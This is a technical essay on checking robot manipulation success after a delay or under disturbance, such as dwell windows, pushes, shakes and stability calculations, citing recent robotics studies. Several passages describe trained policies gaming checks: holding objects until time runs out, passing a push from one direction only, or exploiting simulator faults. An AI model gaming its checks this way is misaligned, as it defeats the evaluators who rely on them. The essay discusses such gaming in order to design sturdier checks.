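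To adapt the design, a researcher could check the outcome once at the usual end of the episode and again after a wait. If training increased the share of rollouts that passed only the first check, the policy would be learning results that do not last. The recording must run long enough for both checks. Huang and colleagues ensured this by letting an episode end early only after it had been scored as a pass or fail under both sets of criteria.

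### When training amplifies an error

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against Robometer, a model that scores robot videos. They added a control by training other policies from the same starting point using the simulator's true measure of completion. Their paper, *CRITICHACK*, also adds a way to predict the outcome before training. The errors in this study involve the wrong object, such as opening the upper drawer instead of the middle one, so its figures are not evidence about delayed failure.

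Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer openings by 10.9 points. Training with the true measure raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer openings roughly unchanged. The success rate alone would not have revealed the increase in wrong-drawer openings under Robometer.

The explanation depends on what each outcome competes with. Training with a penalty for moving too far from the initial policy increases the frequency of outcomes that score above the alternatives. If every instance of an outcome $c$ earns the same reward $r_c$, its new probability is

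$$p(c) \propto p_0(c)\,e^{r_c/\beta}$$

where $p_0(c)$ is its probability before training and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Most of the initial policy's failures scored badly, so opening the wrong drawer scored above average and became more common, even though it scored no higher than success.

The same formula shows how a boundary reward would affect brief successes. In this invented example, success earns 1, failure earns 0 and $e^{1/\beta}$ is 9. The figures are percentages of episodes.

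| Outcome | Before training | Reward at the boundary | Reward after a later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting success | 20 | 60 | 69 |
| Brief success | 5 | 15 | 2 |
| Failure | 75 | 25 | 29 |

Training with the boundary reward triples both brief and lasting successes, so brief ones remain a fifth of the total. If brief successes were quicker to achieve than lasting ones and the reward were discounted, their share would grow. Training with the later check instead makes brief successes rarer than they were at the start.

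Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a test that a researcher can run before training, by running the initial policy, labeling each outcome and comparing the average rewards. The prediction held in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the nine predictions in advance. The test took 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. To apply it to delayed failure, a researcher would have to continue those episodes past the usual end and label which successes lasted.

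Their own stacking task would also need this extension. Its true success measure requires the cube to stay in place, clear of the gripper, for only the last three control steps, so a stack that fell a second later would count as a success.

The test is also limited to outcomes that the initial policy already produces, and Luo and colleagues note that full training can create new behavior. For example, a robot that rarely knocks a cube through its target before training might do so routinely afterward.

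## Checking again after a delay

Delayed verification can use the same success condition and the same checker as an ordinary benchmark. What changes is when the program decides the reward. For the three-block tower, the procedure could go like this:

1. The checker finds the third block in place. The training program notes the time but gives no reward.
2. The robot opens its gripper and moves the arm clear.
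3. The scene runs on for a set time while the robot keeps still.
4. The checker tests the same condition again.
5. The program attaches the verdict to the recording of the robot building the tower, so that training changes the actions that built it.

A dwell window tests every step of the wait, while a single late check tests only the last. A late check needs less data and doesn't fail a run because a block rocks briefly before settling, but it doesn't show when a failure happened, and it misses any failure that was corrected before the check. In the invented run that illustrated the scoring rules, a single check three seconds after the first success would have passed because the tower was standing, although it had already fallen once and would fall again 1.8 seconds later.

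The policy can also stay in control during the wait. Only this version catches a robot knocking over its own tower a few seconds later, and it is the most realistic if the robot will keep running after the task in normal use. If the robot will stop after the task, freezing it during the wait is fairer, because a policy trained only on demonstrations that end at success may act unpredictably afterward.

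### Window lengths in use

*Embodied Playground* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for general-purpose AI models that control simulated robots by writing programs. The benchmark uses different time windows for different tasks.

| Task | What must hold | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Rubik's cube | Cube solved, returned and released | 0.5 s |
| Bookshelf | All the placement rules | 0.5 s |
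| Tower of Hanoi | Rings properly seated in the right arrangement | 1 s |
| Pocket cube | Target state, with no layer partly turned | 1 s |
| Household, precision and moving-object tasks | All the final conditions | 1 s |
| Six-piece interlocking puzzle, taken apart | Required arrangement, with the pieces released | 1 s |
| Same puzzle, assembled | Required arrangement, with the pieces released | 2 s |
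| Launcher with protected objects | Protection rules, after the last required hit | At least 3 s |

The scoring rules list these lengths without explanation, though some of the differences make sense. For example, a projectile can set off rolling balls and falling dominoes, which need time to reach a protected object. Half a second seems short for a bookshelf. By the formula for the falling rod, a thin upright book 20 cm tall that starts a thousandth of a radian past its balance point leans only about two degrees after half a second and takes another third of a second to reach 29 degrees. Whether the checker catches the falling book depends on how much lean the placement rules allow.

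The agent ends an episode by calling `finish`, which scores the evidence already recorded and allows no extra time for settling. Looking through the camera doesn't advance the simulation either. An agent that seats the last ring and calls `finish` at once therefore fails, even if the rings would have stayed in place. It has to keep sending commands until a second of simulated time has passed. In the Tower of Hanoi tasks, this takes 30 of the 18,000 allowed actions. The wait matters more in tasks with moving objects, where the one-second hold has to finish before a deadline that can be as short as five seconds.

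A rule like this is fair only if the agent knows about it, because an agent that doesn't know about a hold would pass or fail depending on whether it happened to pause. Chen and colleagues audited 645 failed attempts by one model, GPT-6 Astra, and found that incomplete disclosure of rules or thresholds affected 574. Their examples are about joint speeds, contact limits and the strength of fixed joints, so the hold windows may have been explained clearly enough. None of the most frequent failure labels is specific to broken holds, so it is unclear how often the windows changed a verdict.

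In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) check the outcome over the final second of the episode. They trained a simulated two-armed spacecraft to approach a tumbling cube, a stand-in for a dead satellite, press a disk against each of two opposite faces and stop it spinning. Every episode lasts 30 seconds unless the cube hits the spacecraft's body. Throughout the final second, the cube must move and turn more slowly than set limits, and both disks must stay in contact with it.

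The rule's one-second hold is meant to reject runs in which the cube's speed dips below the limit only briefly, and its contact requirement is meant to reject a policy that stops the spin and then lets the cube drift off. The policy succeeded in 995 of 1,000 trials. A measure that ignored the grasp gave the same 99.5 percent, so the contact requirement did not lower the success rate.

Most of these captures had to last much longer than one second. Half of the successful trials reached full stability within 5.9 seconds, so the final second began at least 23 seconds later, with the policy in control the whole time. A capture that stabilized at 28 seconds had almost no wait before the final second began. A check at a fixed time therefore tests early results more severely than late ones, as with the last part placed on LIBERO-Industry's conveyors. Starting a timer when the result first appears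 would test every result for the same length of time, as long as the episode can run past its usual limit.

### A handover that needed more than two seconds

If the required hold is too brief, the check passes results that fail soon afterward. The check can also reject good results that arrive slowly, because the deadline for completing the hold is too tight. The deadline was clearly too tight in the handover experiments in *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory*.

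In the study's handover task, ALOHA cube transfer, the right arm passes a cube to the left. The benchmark gives full credit as soon as the left gripper touches the cube off the table, which is before the handover is complete. The study therefore adds a test called strict success. Within two seconds of that first credit, the left gripper must hold the cube for 25 control steps in a row, or half a second. The right gripper must have let go, and the cube must not have gone back to the table. (A hold through the last half second of the recording can also count.) In the notation used earlier for reaching and holding a result, the main requirement is roughly

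$$F_{[0,\,1.5]}\,G_{[0,\,0.5]}\,\text{held by the left gripper alone}$$

with time measured in seconds from the first credit. The hold has to begin within 1.5 seconds so that it can finish within two.

The cube counts as held when both fingers of the gripper have touched it within the last ten steps, it is off the table, and its center is more than 1 cm above its resting height. The ten-step allowance keeps a momentary gap in the simulated contact from counting as a release.

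The table compares the study's own memory-based policy with four others trained on the same 40 human demonstrations. The figures are percentages of episodes.

| Policy | Benchmark success within 24 s | Strict success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 78.8 | 70.2 | 8.6 |
| Memory-based policy | 76.4 | 64.0 | 12.4 |
| X-VLA | 75.2 | 68.0 | 7.2 |
| ACT | 71.7 | 65.3 | 6.4 |
| SmolVLA | 65.2 | 60.8 | 4.4 |

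The memory-based policy falls from second place to fourth under the stricter test, although its gap to ACT is too small to be very meaningful. From these figures alone, the policy appears to drop more cubes than its rivals.

A longer test, called Held, suggests that this conclusion would be hasty. It leaves the trained policy in control for another five or ten seconds after first crediting a success, then checks whether the left gripper holds the cube throughout the final half second. The study applied Held to a version of the memory-based policy trained with a different error measure, which produced the earlier finding that 120 of 183 rejected handovers were just slow. For that version, the strict test was probably wrong in about two-thirds of the cases where it overturned a success.

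A likely contributor is that the policy averages over many demonstrations in which people closed the gripper at slightly different times. Before correction, this averaging spreads the closing motion over 37 to 72 steps, compared with 13 in the demonstrations. At 50 steps per second, 72 steps take 1.44 seconds. If the receiving gripper closed that slowly after first touching the cube, closing and holding would take 1.94 of the two seconds available, leaving almost no time for the right hand to let go.

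The Held test requires the left gripper to hold the cube but doesn't mention the right one, so a robot that kept both grippers on the cube for ten seconds would pass. Some of the 120 could be unfinished handovers of this kind. Adding the strict test's condition on the right gripper would show whether any are. All 183 episodes failed the strict test, so they can't show the opposite error, in which a cube passes that test and falls later.

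Checks at five and ten seconds agreed in 99.5 percent of episodes, so for this task waiting five seconds is nearly as informative as waiting ten. The problem was the two-second limit, and there is no sign that the half-second hold was too short. A longer deadline with the same hold would have accepted many of the slow handovers. The agreement probably doesn't carry over to objects left on their own, since a gripper closed around a rigid cube is unlikely to lose it between the fifth second and the tenth, whereas a plastic cap keeps losing preload for days.

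The timer also started too early, when the left gripper first touched the cube, so the two seconds had to cover the rest of the handover as well as the hold. Starting it when the right gripper lets go would separate whether the robot finished in time from whether the result lasted.

### Cameras and soft objects

All these checks read exact positions or contacts from a simulator. A physical robot would have to rely partly on cameras. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that needs only images and the instruction. A vision-language model first writes down what success should look like, using the initial scene and a generated picture of the goal. It then checks those conditions against six late frames from each of three cameras. Several views help when the gripper hides the object, and several frames can show that a block is still moving when it would look at rest in a single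 frame.

On 6,500 simulated kitchen episodes, PROVE agreed with human labels 96.8 percent of the time, compared with 69.1 percent for the simulator's own checks. But the people who labeled the episodes saw the initial scene and the same kind of late frames that PROVE uses. In PROVE-Lite, a smaller and faster version, those frames cover the last second of the episode. If a tower is standing in the final frame and falls a second later, both the model and the person could reasonably label the episode a success. The agreement is therefore good evidence that PROVE can interpret a scene, but little evidence that the scene stays that way.

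It should be easy to take the frames after the wait instead. PROVE-Lite judges an episode in 0.27 seconds, so the wait would usually take longer than the judging. Some errors would remain. PROVE mostly makes mistakes when judging whether an appliance has been switched on or a door or lid is fully closed, where the evidence is brief, hidden or a few millimeters wide. A refrigerator door that is almost shut will look the same a minute later unless it swings open in the meantime.

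Soft objects raise a different problem, because they can wobble for a long time without going anywhere. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RFW-S*, built a collection of 83,365 simulated sponges, towels, bags and other soft things, and tested each one by dropping and squeezing it. One of their measurements was a settling ratio:

$$\text{settling ratio} = \frac{\text{average speed over the last fifth of the observation}}{\text{peak speed}}$$

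Both speeds are for the object's center. A ratio above 0.05 was meant to show that the object had not settled, but experts who watched 38 clips above this limit judged that the object had settled in 37 of them. Guo and colleagues therefore kept the ratio as a diagnostic and did not use it to accept or reject objects.

Three soft solids also moved much more slowly near the end of a drop test when the test ran longer. Their average speeds were 0.160, 0.054 and 0.085 m/s after 420 simulation steps, and 0.002, 0.002 and 0.012 m/s after 1,200 steps. All three would have exceeded the 0.05 m/s limit in SafeManip's release rule after 420 steps but met it after 1,200.

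The evidence is limited, since each clip had only one rater, the longer test covered three solids, and none of it addressed whether a robot had put something down safely. It still suggests that a checker for soft objects shouldn't treat slight motion as failure. If the task is to put a towel in a basket, checking later that the towel is in the basket and out of the gripper is closer to what a person wants than checking that it has stopped moving.

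### What waiting costs

Waiting adds little training time in simulation. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues ran 4,096 copies of their spacecraft at once and finished training in about 50 minutes. Adding ten seconds to every 30-second episode would have added roughly 15 minutes, if training time grew in proportion.

A physical robot doesn't have that advantage. If an attempt and its reset take 30 seconds, 1,000 attempts take a little over eight hours. Waiting five seconds after every attempt adds less than an hour and a half. A one-minute wait brings the total to 25 hours, and a one-hour wait brings it to six weeks. Only apparent successes need the wait, and skipping it for the rest saves the most time early in training, when few attempts appear to succeed. With caps and pressed joints, the robot can set each finished part aside and start the next one during the wait. This is harder with a tower,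 because moving it disturbs it.

The longer the wait, the harder it is to know why something failed. A tower found on the floor after an hour may have been badly built, or someone may have bumped the table. In a simulator, a researcher can save the state at the moment of release and run it forward twice, once with the robot frozen and once with the policy in control. If the tower falls in both runs, the placement caused the failure, but if it falls only with the policy in control, the robot's later movements did. On a real table, a tower built carefully by hand and left beside the robot's could help reveal disturbances such as slammed doors.

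Recording when things went wrong also helps. Embodied Playground categorizes each failed trial by the first violation recorded or by the reason the trial ended, but Chen and colleagues warn that these categories do not establish whether the agent, the controller or the simulator caused the failure.

### Getting a late verdict back to the right action

A reward that arrives after a wait has to change the actions taken before it. Lyu and colleagues use a common method, generalized advantage estimation, to carry a reward at the end of an episode back to earlier actions. The method keeps a running prediction $\hat{v}(s)$ of future reward from each state $s$. At each step it measures the surprise, meaning the difference between the prediction and what then happened, and gives each action a share of the surprises that follow:

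$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{v}(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1, and $\hat{A}_t$ is the credit for the action at step $t$. The spacecraft policy used $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\lambda = 0.95$ and took 50 actions per second. With these settings, an action's credit includes about 6 percent of a surprise that comes one second later, and less than a millionth of one that comes five seconds later.

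Training can still work because the predictions improve. Once $\hat{v}$ has learned that leaning towers tend to fall, its estimate drops as soon as the robot places the block badly, and training attributes the drop to that action. As with bootstrapping at a time limit, though, $\hat{v}$ can learn this only from episodes in which some towers fall.

If the robot keeps still during the wait, the program can leave the wait out of the training record and credit the verdict to the last action before the wait. This avoids the discounting problem described earlier and keeps the wait, however long, from weakening the verdict's effect on the builder's actions. If the policy stays in control, its actions during the wait belong in the record, but there can be fewer of them. If each decision covers half a second of motion, the policy makes only ten decisions in five seconds, and at the same settings an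 action ten decisions back gets 57 percent of the surprise.

There is some evidence that an outside judge's end-of-episode verdict can improve a policy. On 15 kitchen tasks, Lyu and colleagues raised the success rate from 50.2 to 54.6 percent by using PROVE-Lite's pass-or-fail verdict as the reward, and to 56.6 percent when they also gave failed attempts a little partial credit. Training with the simulator's own check reached 52.0 percent. The gains are modest, PROVE also graded the final policies, and none of the rewards involved waiting after the episode ended.

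Labels that arrive the next morning are harder to use because many reinforcement learning methods, including the one in that experiment, learn from attempts by the current policy or one very close to it. By the time the overnight result for a cap is in, the policy may have changed hundreds of times. Slow labels are probably better used to train the kind of predictor described earlier, which can estimate at release whether the cap will hold, so that training doesn't have to wait. Occasional overnight checks would make sure the predictor stays accurate as the policy changes.

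### Letting go first

A dwell window, like a reward at every step, encourages the robot to keep holding the block until time runs out, unless the success condition requires release. A tower held this way can fall as soon as the arm lets go. It is unknown how often trained policies learn to do this, but the incentive is clear enough that designers should remove it.

A delayed check usually requires the robot to release the object before the timer starts. Embodied Playground does this for its interlocking puzzles, and its Rubik's cube task requires a "fresh" half second of stability, so time spent gripping the cube doesn't count. The arm should also be some distance away, because an open gripper can still prop up a block. If the robot touches the object again, the timer should reset.

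PROVE-Lite's partial credit also discourages keeping the object in the gripper. It labels this outcome separately and scores it only slightly higher than one where the object never reached its target. In a task with only one condition, such an attempt would earn 0.04, compared with 1 for a full success.

Freezing the robot after release goes further because it prevents the robot from steadying the object during the wait. If the policy has to stay in control, the program can randomize the length of the wait so that the robot can't learn to let the object go after a fixed time, such as two seconds.

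A check can't require release when the task is to hold the object, because that would make success impossible. For example, a handover ends with the cube in the left gripper, and a captured satellite has to stay captured. In these cases the program can only keep the policy running and monitor the object long enough for a weak grip to fail.

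## Disturbing the result to see whether it holds

A light push immediately shows that a tower's top block is only just supported, while waiting may not. The robot can apply the push, or a program can disturb a simulated copy of the scene. A designer who knows the shapes, masses and friction well enough can instead calculate how hard a push the tower would withstand.

### Shaking a grasp and pushing a tower

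Grasps are the easiest results to disturb, because the robot already has hold of the object. It can lift the object, wait, turn the gripper and shake it. Turning changes the direction of gravity relative to the fingers, so an object that hung straight down may start to twist between them. Shaking adds to the object's effective weight. If the hand accelerates upward at $a$, the earlier condition for a two-fingered grip becomes

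$$2\mu N \ge m(g + a)$$

Suppose the hand moves 1 cm up and 1 cm down from its starting height, 3.5 times a second. Its peak acceleration is about half of $g$, so the grip briefly needs about 1.5 times the force that would hold the object still. In the earlier example of a soft object between locked fingers, a grip with 1.3 times the minimum force let the object slip after three and a half minutes. Shaking the hand this way would make that object slide a little on every stroke, so a few seconds of shaking would replace a wait of several minutes.

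A grip with twice the minimum force would pass the same shake, but in that example it failed after 28 hours. A more violent shake would reject that grip, but it would also reject a steel tool held with equal force, even though steel hardly relaxes. Shaking measures only the grip's current force, so an engineer still has to know the material to predict how that force will change.

The outcome of a shake can also be used to train the robot. In *Supervision via Competition* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and Gupta set an adversary to shake a grasped object or snatch it away, and used the outcome to train the grasper. With this kind of reward, a grasp that barely lifts the object gets no reward if the adversary dislodges it, even though it would have passed a check at the top of the lift. An adversary that learns can also keep looking for weak grasps, whereas the robot learns nothing more from a fixed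 shake once every grasp survives it.

With a tower, the direction of the push matters as much as its strength. Suppose each cube in the earlier stack of three 5 cm cubes, each shifted to the right by 0.3 of its width, weighs 125 g, and the friction coefficient is 0.4. A push to the right at the middle of the top cube starts to tip the upper two cubes at about 0.08 N, the weight of 8 g. A push to the left at the same height has no effect until it reaches 0.49 N, when the top cube starts to slide. A robot that tested the stack with a 0.3 N push to the left would wrongly conclude it was sturdy.

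A force of 0.08 N is also very small for a robot arm to apply accurately, so tilting the table may be easier. The upper two cubes tip when the table slopes down to the right by about three degrees. The angle at which a tower falls is a convenient measure of how stable it is in that direction.

### Disturbing a simulated copy

A simulator can save a scene, disturb a copy and start again from the saved version as often as necessary. Ferrad, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Placeit! A Framework for Learning Robot Object Placement Skills*, use this to choose between ways of placing rigid objects. Their software first searches for poses in which one object comes to rest on, inside or hanging from another. Some of these poses are like a pencil balanced on its point, at rest only because nothing has disturbed them. To find such cases, the software tests each final pose as follows:

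1. It shifts the object slightly along or around one randomly chosen axis, by an amount that depends on the object's mass.
2. It applies gravity for a further period.
3. It measures the variance of the object's pose over that period. A low variance means that the object hardly moved after the shift.
4. It compares the variance with a threshold.
5. It repeats the test $M$ times, because a single shift may miss the direction in which the object is weak.

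More repetitions take more computing time but miss fewer weaknesses. If one in five of the possible shifts would dislodge an object, ten random shifts will all miss the problem 11 percent of the time, and twenty will miss it about 1 percent of the time.

The variance measures movement after the shift, so the object does not have to return to its original pose. A mug that starts 5 mm further along a table and stays there passes, which is sensible because it is as stable as before. The threshold is harder to justify because the variance combines changes in position and rotation, which have no common unit. Ferrad and colleagues therefore chose the threshold by experiment. They acknowledge that this makes the label "robust" subjective but argue that the test can still show which poses are more stable than others.

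They then had a real robot arm attempt seven tasks, using either randomly selected poses from the simulator or poses that had passed the test. The table gives the percentage of successful placements.

| Task | Random poses | Poses that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Mug on table | 100 | 100 |
| Banana on table | 90 | 100 |
| Bowl on plate | 90 | 100 |
| Spoon in mug | 60 | 90 |
| Peg in hole | 56 | 78 |
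| Screwdriver on support | 40 | 60 |
| Mug on hanger | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 62 | 90 |

About half of the average gain comes from the hanging mug. Without that task, the averages would be 73 and 88 percent, which is still a useful improvement, although each task had few trials.

An attempt counted as a success if the object came to rest in roughly the pose the simulator had predicted. The failures therefore included objects that fell as the robot let go, and may also have included objects that settled safely in another position. A pose that survives small shifts also tolerates small errors by the robot, which probably explains most of the improvement. The trials do not show how long the successful placements would have lasted.

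Faults in the simulator can also affect the verdict. In the simulator Ferrad and colleagues used, a mug standing on its base was more stable than one upside down, though they say a real mug is about equally stable either way. They attribute the difference to how the simulator models contact between the table and the 3D scan of the mug. A test like this can therefore reject a good placement because of a rough patch in the object's digital model.

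### Estimating the chance of a fall

A robot is often uncertain about an object's physical properties as well as its position. A box may be heavier on one side than it looks, or a plate more slippery. *PhyScensis* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes such properties in a stability test for software that generates cluttered scenes for robot training. Each simulated disturbance changes eleven numbers: three each for position, rotation and center of mass, and one each for friction and mass.

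The program draws $N$ random disturbances, with a preset standard deviation for each number, and simulates what happens. It records $y_j = 1$ if disturbance $j$ causes a fall and $y_j = 0$ otherwise. The estimated probability of failure is then a weighted average:

$$p_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,y_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = e^{-d_j^2/2}$$

Here $d_j$ is the size of the disturbance, measured in standard deviations across all eleven numbers. The weighting counts small disturbances more than large ones, which has the same effect as making every standard deviation about 30 percent smaller. The estimate therefore describes somewhat gentler disturbances than the program simulated.

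A probability is more informative than a pass or fail because it distinguishes a stack that falls in 5 percent of simulations from one that falls in 60 percent. But it also depends on the preset standard deviations, and doubling them would raise the failure probability of almost any stack. To make the probability meaningful for a particular robot, a designer would have to base the standard deviations on measured placement errors and on how much friction and mass vary between real objects.

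Wang and colleagues also run the method in reverse to create unstable scenes. The program selects the version most likely to fall from the disturbed versions that stayed up, then repeats the search from there. It can produce stacks that stand on their own but collapse under more than 90 percent of the sampled disturbances.

Such stacks would make good test cases for success checkers, since they would pass a one-second hold and probably a much longer wait. Because the program can move the center of mass inside an object, it could even build a stack that looks secure but is close to tipping.

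The main physical measure in the *PhyScensis* experiments, by contrast, is how far objects move during 400 simulation steps under gravity alone. A sturdy stack and a barely balanced one would both score close to zero.

### Correcting a design before the robot builds it

The same kind of test can improve a design before it is built. *Blox-Net* (Goldberg, Kondap and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a vision-language model designs simple structures, such as a sofa or a shark, from 3D-printed blocks. A program then adjusts the design to tolerate small errors, and a robot arm builds it.

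For each block, the program tries 80 nearby positions, spread over ten circles with radii from 1 to 15 mm. A position counts as unstable if, after about two seconds of simulated time, the block has moved more than 1 cm or turned more than 0.1 rad (about 6 degrees). The program then moves the block to the average of the positions that were stable and free of collisions. It repeats this for the whole structure until no block needs adjusting or it has adjusted each block ten times.

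A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose a block's center of mass is 3 mm inside the edge of a wide support, and the program tests only movements of up to 15 mm along one line. The stable positions run from 15 mm further in to 3 mm further out, so their average is 6 mm further in. Moving the block there puts its center of mass 9 mm from the edge, and another round puts it at 12 mm. Each round halves the difference between this distance and the 15 mm limit.

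Goldberg and colleagues had the robot build each of five designs ten times with the adjustments and ten times without them. It completed 48 of the 50 adjusted structures and 14 of the 50 originals. It completed the largest design, a ten-block Taj Mahal, once without the adjustments and all ten times with them.

The program also moves blocks apart when they are too close together, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stability. Some of the original designs failed when a slightly misplaced block hit its neighbor.

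Most of the failures also seem to have happened during placement. In the original designs, the robot placed an average of 67 percent of blocks correctly, and 72 percent were in the right position at the end. The second figure is higher because later placements sometimes corrected earlier mistakes. Some blocks may also have fallen after being placed correctly, but too few to lower the total. Blox-Net is therefore strong evidence that a design with wider margins is easier to build, but weaker evidence about what happens to it afterwards.

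Adding a test of the finished structure would be easy. The robot builds on a plate, uses its arm to photograph the result, and then tips the plate to return the blocks to their tray. If it tipped the plate slowly and recorded the angle at which the first block moved, every build would also produce a measurement of stability.

### Calculating how much force a structure can resist

Nadeau and Kelly (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of Assemblies in Frictional Contact*, use a calculation instead of a push. They define robustness as the largest force someone could apply at a given point, in a given direction, before anything in the structure moves.

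The calculation starts with the forces already acting between touching objects. Many combinations of forces could keep the structure in balance, just as the four legs of a table can share its weight in different ways. The method uses the combination with the smallest sum of squared forces, which corresponds to the least energy stored in slightly compressed contacts. Every object must be in equilibrium, no contact may pull, and the sideways force at each contact must stay within the friction limit.

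Next comes slipping. Let a contact carry a normal force $f_n$ and a sideways force $f_t$, and let the push have strength $s$, with components $e_n$ and $e_t$ in the same directions. The contact slips when

$$\lVert f_t + s\,e_t \rVert = \mu\,\lVert f_n + s\,e_n \rVert$$

Surfaces that share a load can resist the sum of their limits, but in a chain of objects the weakest surface sets the limit. In the three-cube stack, the surface under the top cube carries the weight of one cube and the surface below it carries two, so a push on the top cube makes the upper surface slip first. For more complicated structures, a standard algorithm for maximum flow through a network finds the limit.

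Toppling requires a separate calculation. The method considers each group of objects that could tip together and each edge about which the group could turn. It divides the torque holding the group down by the leverage of the push. The robustness is the smaller of the limits for slipping and toppling:

$$R = \min(R_{\text{slip}}, R_{\text{topple}})$$

The three-cube stack has such different limits in the two directions because toppling sets the limit to the right, at 0.08 N, and slipping sets the limit to the left, at 0.49 N.

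Nadeau and Kelly tested the method on three structures simple enough to solve by hand. The table gives the average error, in percent, for their method and three alternatives.

| Method | Single cube | Three stacked cubes | Slab on two legs | Time for the stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their calculation | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 s |
| Quick estimate, treating each object separately | 0 | 30 | 44 | 0.2 s |
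| Numerical optimization for every push | 11 | 10 | 9 | 205 s |
| Simulated pushes | 22 | 26 | 67 | 10 s |

The poor result for simulated pushes comes from one simple procedure, which applied a force for a single time step and looked for motion above a small threshold. The hand calculations use the same idealized model of rigid objects and friction as the new method, so an error of 1 percent shows that the method solves the idealized problem correctly. A real stack could differ from the answer by much more.

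Small errors in position matter most when the structure is fragile. The upper part of the three-cube stack has a margin of 2.5 mm, so if a camera misjudges its position by 1 mm, the calculated force is wrong by 40 percent. Nadeau and Kelly assume exact shapes, positions and friction, and note that real friction can vary considerably across a surface. They suggest underestimating the masses of objects to add a safety margin. The time needed can also grow exponentially with the number of objects, though treating very heavy ones as fixed reduces this time.

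The calculation works poorly for press-fitted pins and tightened bolts. It assumes the smallest contact forces that keep everything in balance, but a tight hole squeezes a pin much harder than that. The method would underestimate how firmly the hole holds the pin, and could not distinguish a tight fit from a loose one.

Estimates of robustness can guide a robot before it places a loose object. Planners usually propose a pose, work out where the objects would touch and then evaluate it. The planner in *Stable Object Placement Planning from Contact Point Robustness* (Nadeau and Kelly, 2024) first selects contact points that can bear a load, then looks for a pose that rests on them. Using a quick estimate of robustness, it found placements about 20 times faster than the same planner without this guidance. A real robot also used the planner for 50 placements across ten experiments.

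On six standard scenes, replacing the quick estimate with the full calculation only modestly raised the average force needed to disturb the weakest point, from 1.55 N to 1.66 N. On three scenes in which objects supported one another in more complicated ways, it raised the force from 0.4 N to 0.5 N and cut planning time by 40 percent. These forces were calculated, not measured. Half a newton is only about the weight of an egg, so even the best available placement can be easy to knock over by accident.

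### A part can be stable in the wrong place

The mildest disturbance is to let go of the object. *AssemState* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests furniture parts this way in simulation, after AI models have positioned them using an assembly manual. The simulator releases one part while the rest of the furniture stays fixed. The part passes if it moves less than 0.05 units of length, drops less than 0.05 units and turns less than 12 degrees.

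When GPT-5 chose the positions and corrected them over three rounds, 96 of 243 parts (39.5 percent) passed the release test, but none of the 243 was within the study's strict tolerance of its correct pose. The release test is therefore useful only alongside a check that each part is in the correct pose.

Judged by the release test alone, an earlier version of the system without the corrections was better, with 109 parts passing. But its parts were further from their reference positions, with an average shape mismatch of 5.3, compared with 1.8 after the corrections.

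Qi and colleagues also recalculated the results with all three limits tightened or relaxed together. The pass rate changed continuously, so the chosen limits did not mark a natural boundary between stable and unstable parts. The fewest parts met the limit on movement, and many more met the limit on rotation. Two studies with slightly different limits could report different pass rates for equally good placements. Publishing the measured movements as well as the verdicts would let readers apply their own limits.

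The simulation is also crude. It replaces each part with the smallest upright box that encloses it, so a chair leg leaning at 45 degrees becomes a broad block that may stand on its own. Qi and colleagues state that the test does not cover fastening, the constraints on inserting one part into another, or detailed contact between surfaces, so a shelf could pass while resting on pegs that the robot had never pushed in.

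### Choosing a fair disturbance

A test can also be too harsh or irrelevant. The best test resembles what will happen to the object next. If a mobile robot will carry a stack across a room, for example, the test should measure how quickly the robot can accelerate without toppling the stack.

Nadeau and Kelly's method can answer that by dividing the robustness at the center of mass by the mass. In one of their examples, a cube resting against a slope withstands an acceleration of 11.8 m/s² in one direction but only 3.27 m/s² in the opposite direction. A second cube behind the first raises the lower limit by 30 percent but reduces the limits to either side. Turning the structure before setting off could therefore matter more than driving slowly. A sideways push is almost meaningless for a bottle cap. Shaking and dropping the bottle, as in Syal's shipping tests, is much closer to real use. Production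 lines use pull tests for similar reasons.

Physical tests can also damage good results. A push too weak to topple a tower may still slide a block towards the edge. In the three-cube stack, a 1 mm slide would use up 40 percent of the upper cubes' margin, so the robot should check the position again after the push. Twisting a cap far enough to measure its removal torque loosens it, and a vibration test can use up a bolt's preload. This damage matters less in training, where the robot will usually take the tower down anyway. For parts intended for use, an engineer can test a sample or disturb only a simulated copy.

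A policy might also learn to pass the test without producing a better result. If the push always goes to the left, the robot can earn the reward with a tower that resists pushes to the left but falls under a light push to the right, like the three-cube stack. Varying the direction, height and strength of the push removes that shortcut. A robot could still pass a shaking test by gripping a paper cup so hard that it crushes it, or a loosening test by tightening a cap until the thread strips. The success condition therefore needs an upper limit on force as well as a test for weakness. In simulation, the policy could also learn to depend on faults such as the one that affected the upside-down mug.

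A designer can check whether a policy has learned only to resist the disturbances it trained with by keeping one kind out of training and using it as a test. If a robot has trained only with pushes, its towers should also survive steeper tilts than they did before training. If they survive harder pushes but fall at the same tilt angle as before, the policy has probably learned only to resist pushes.

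## Factories and deployed robots

Manufacturers also have to find products that pass at first and fail later, but they cannot reset the scene and repeat the task, and they need to sell most of what they test. They mostly check a small sample after a delay, or test every item under a load similar to or greater than that of normal use. By contrast, Amazon's published results for a robot that stocks warehouse shelves do not cover what happens after it places an item.

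### Opening caps a day later

Bottling lines check caps by unscrewing a few and measuring the torque needed, called the removal torque. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Application and Removal Torque* (1997) covers this measurement for caps tightened to a known torque. The result depends on the time since tightening, because caps and liners relax. The *Torque Guide* from the Cary Company, a packaging supplier, explains that removal torque is more informative once the cap has settled, typically after about 24 hours. By then it is usually 40 to 60 percent of the application torque.

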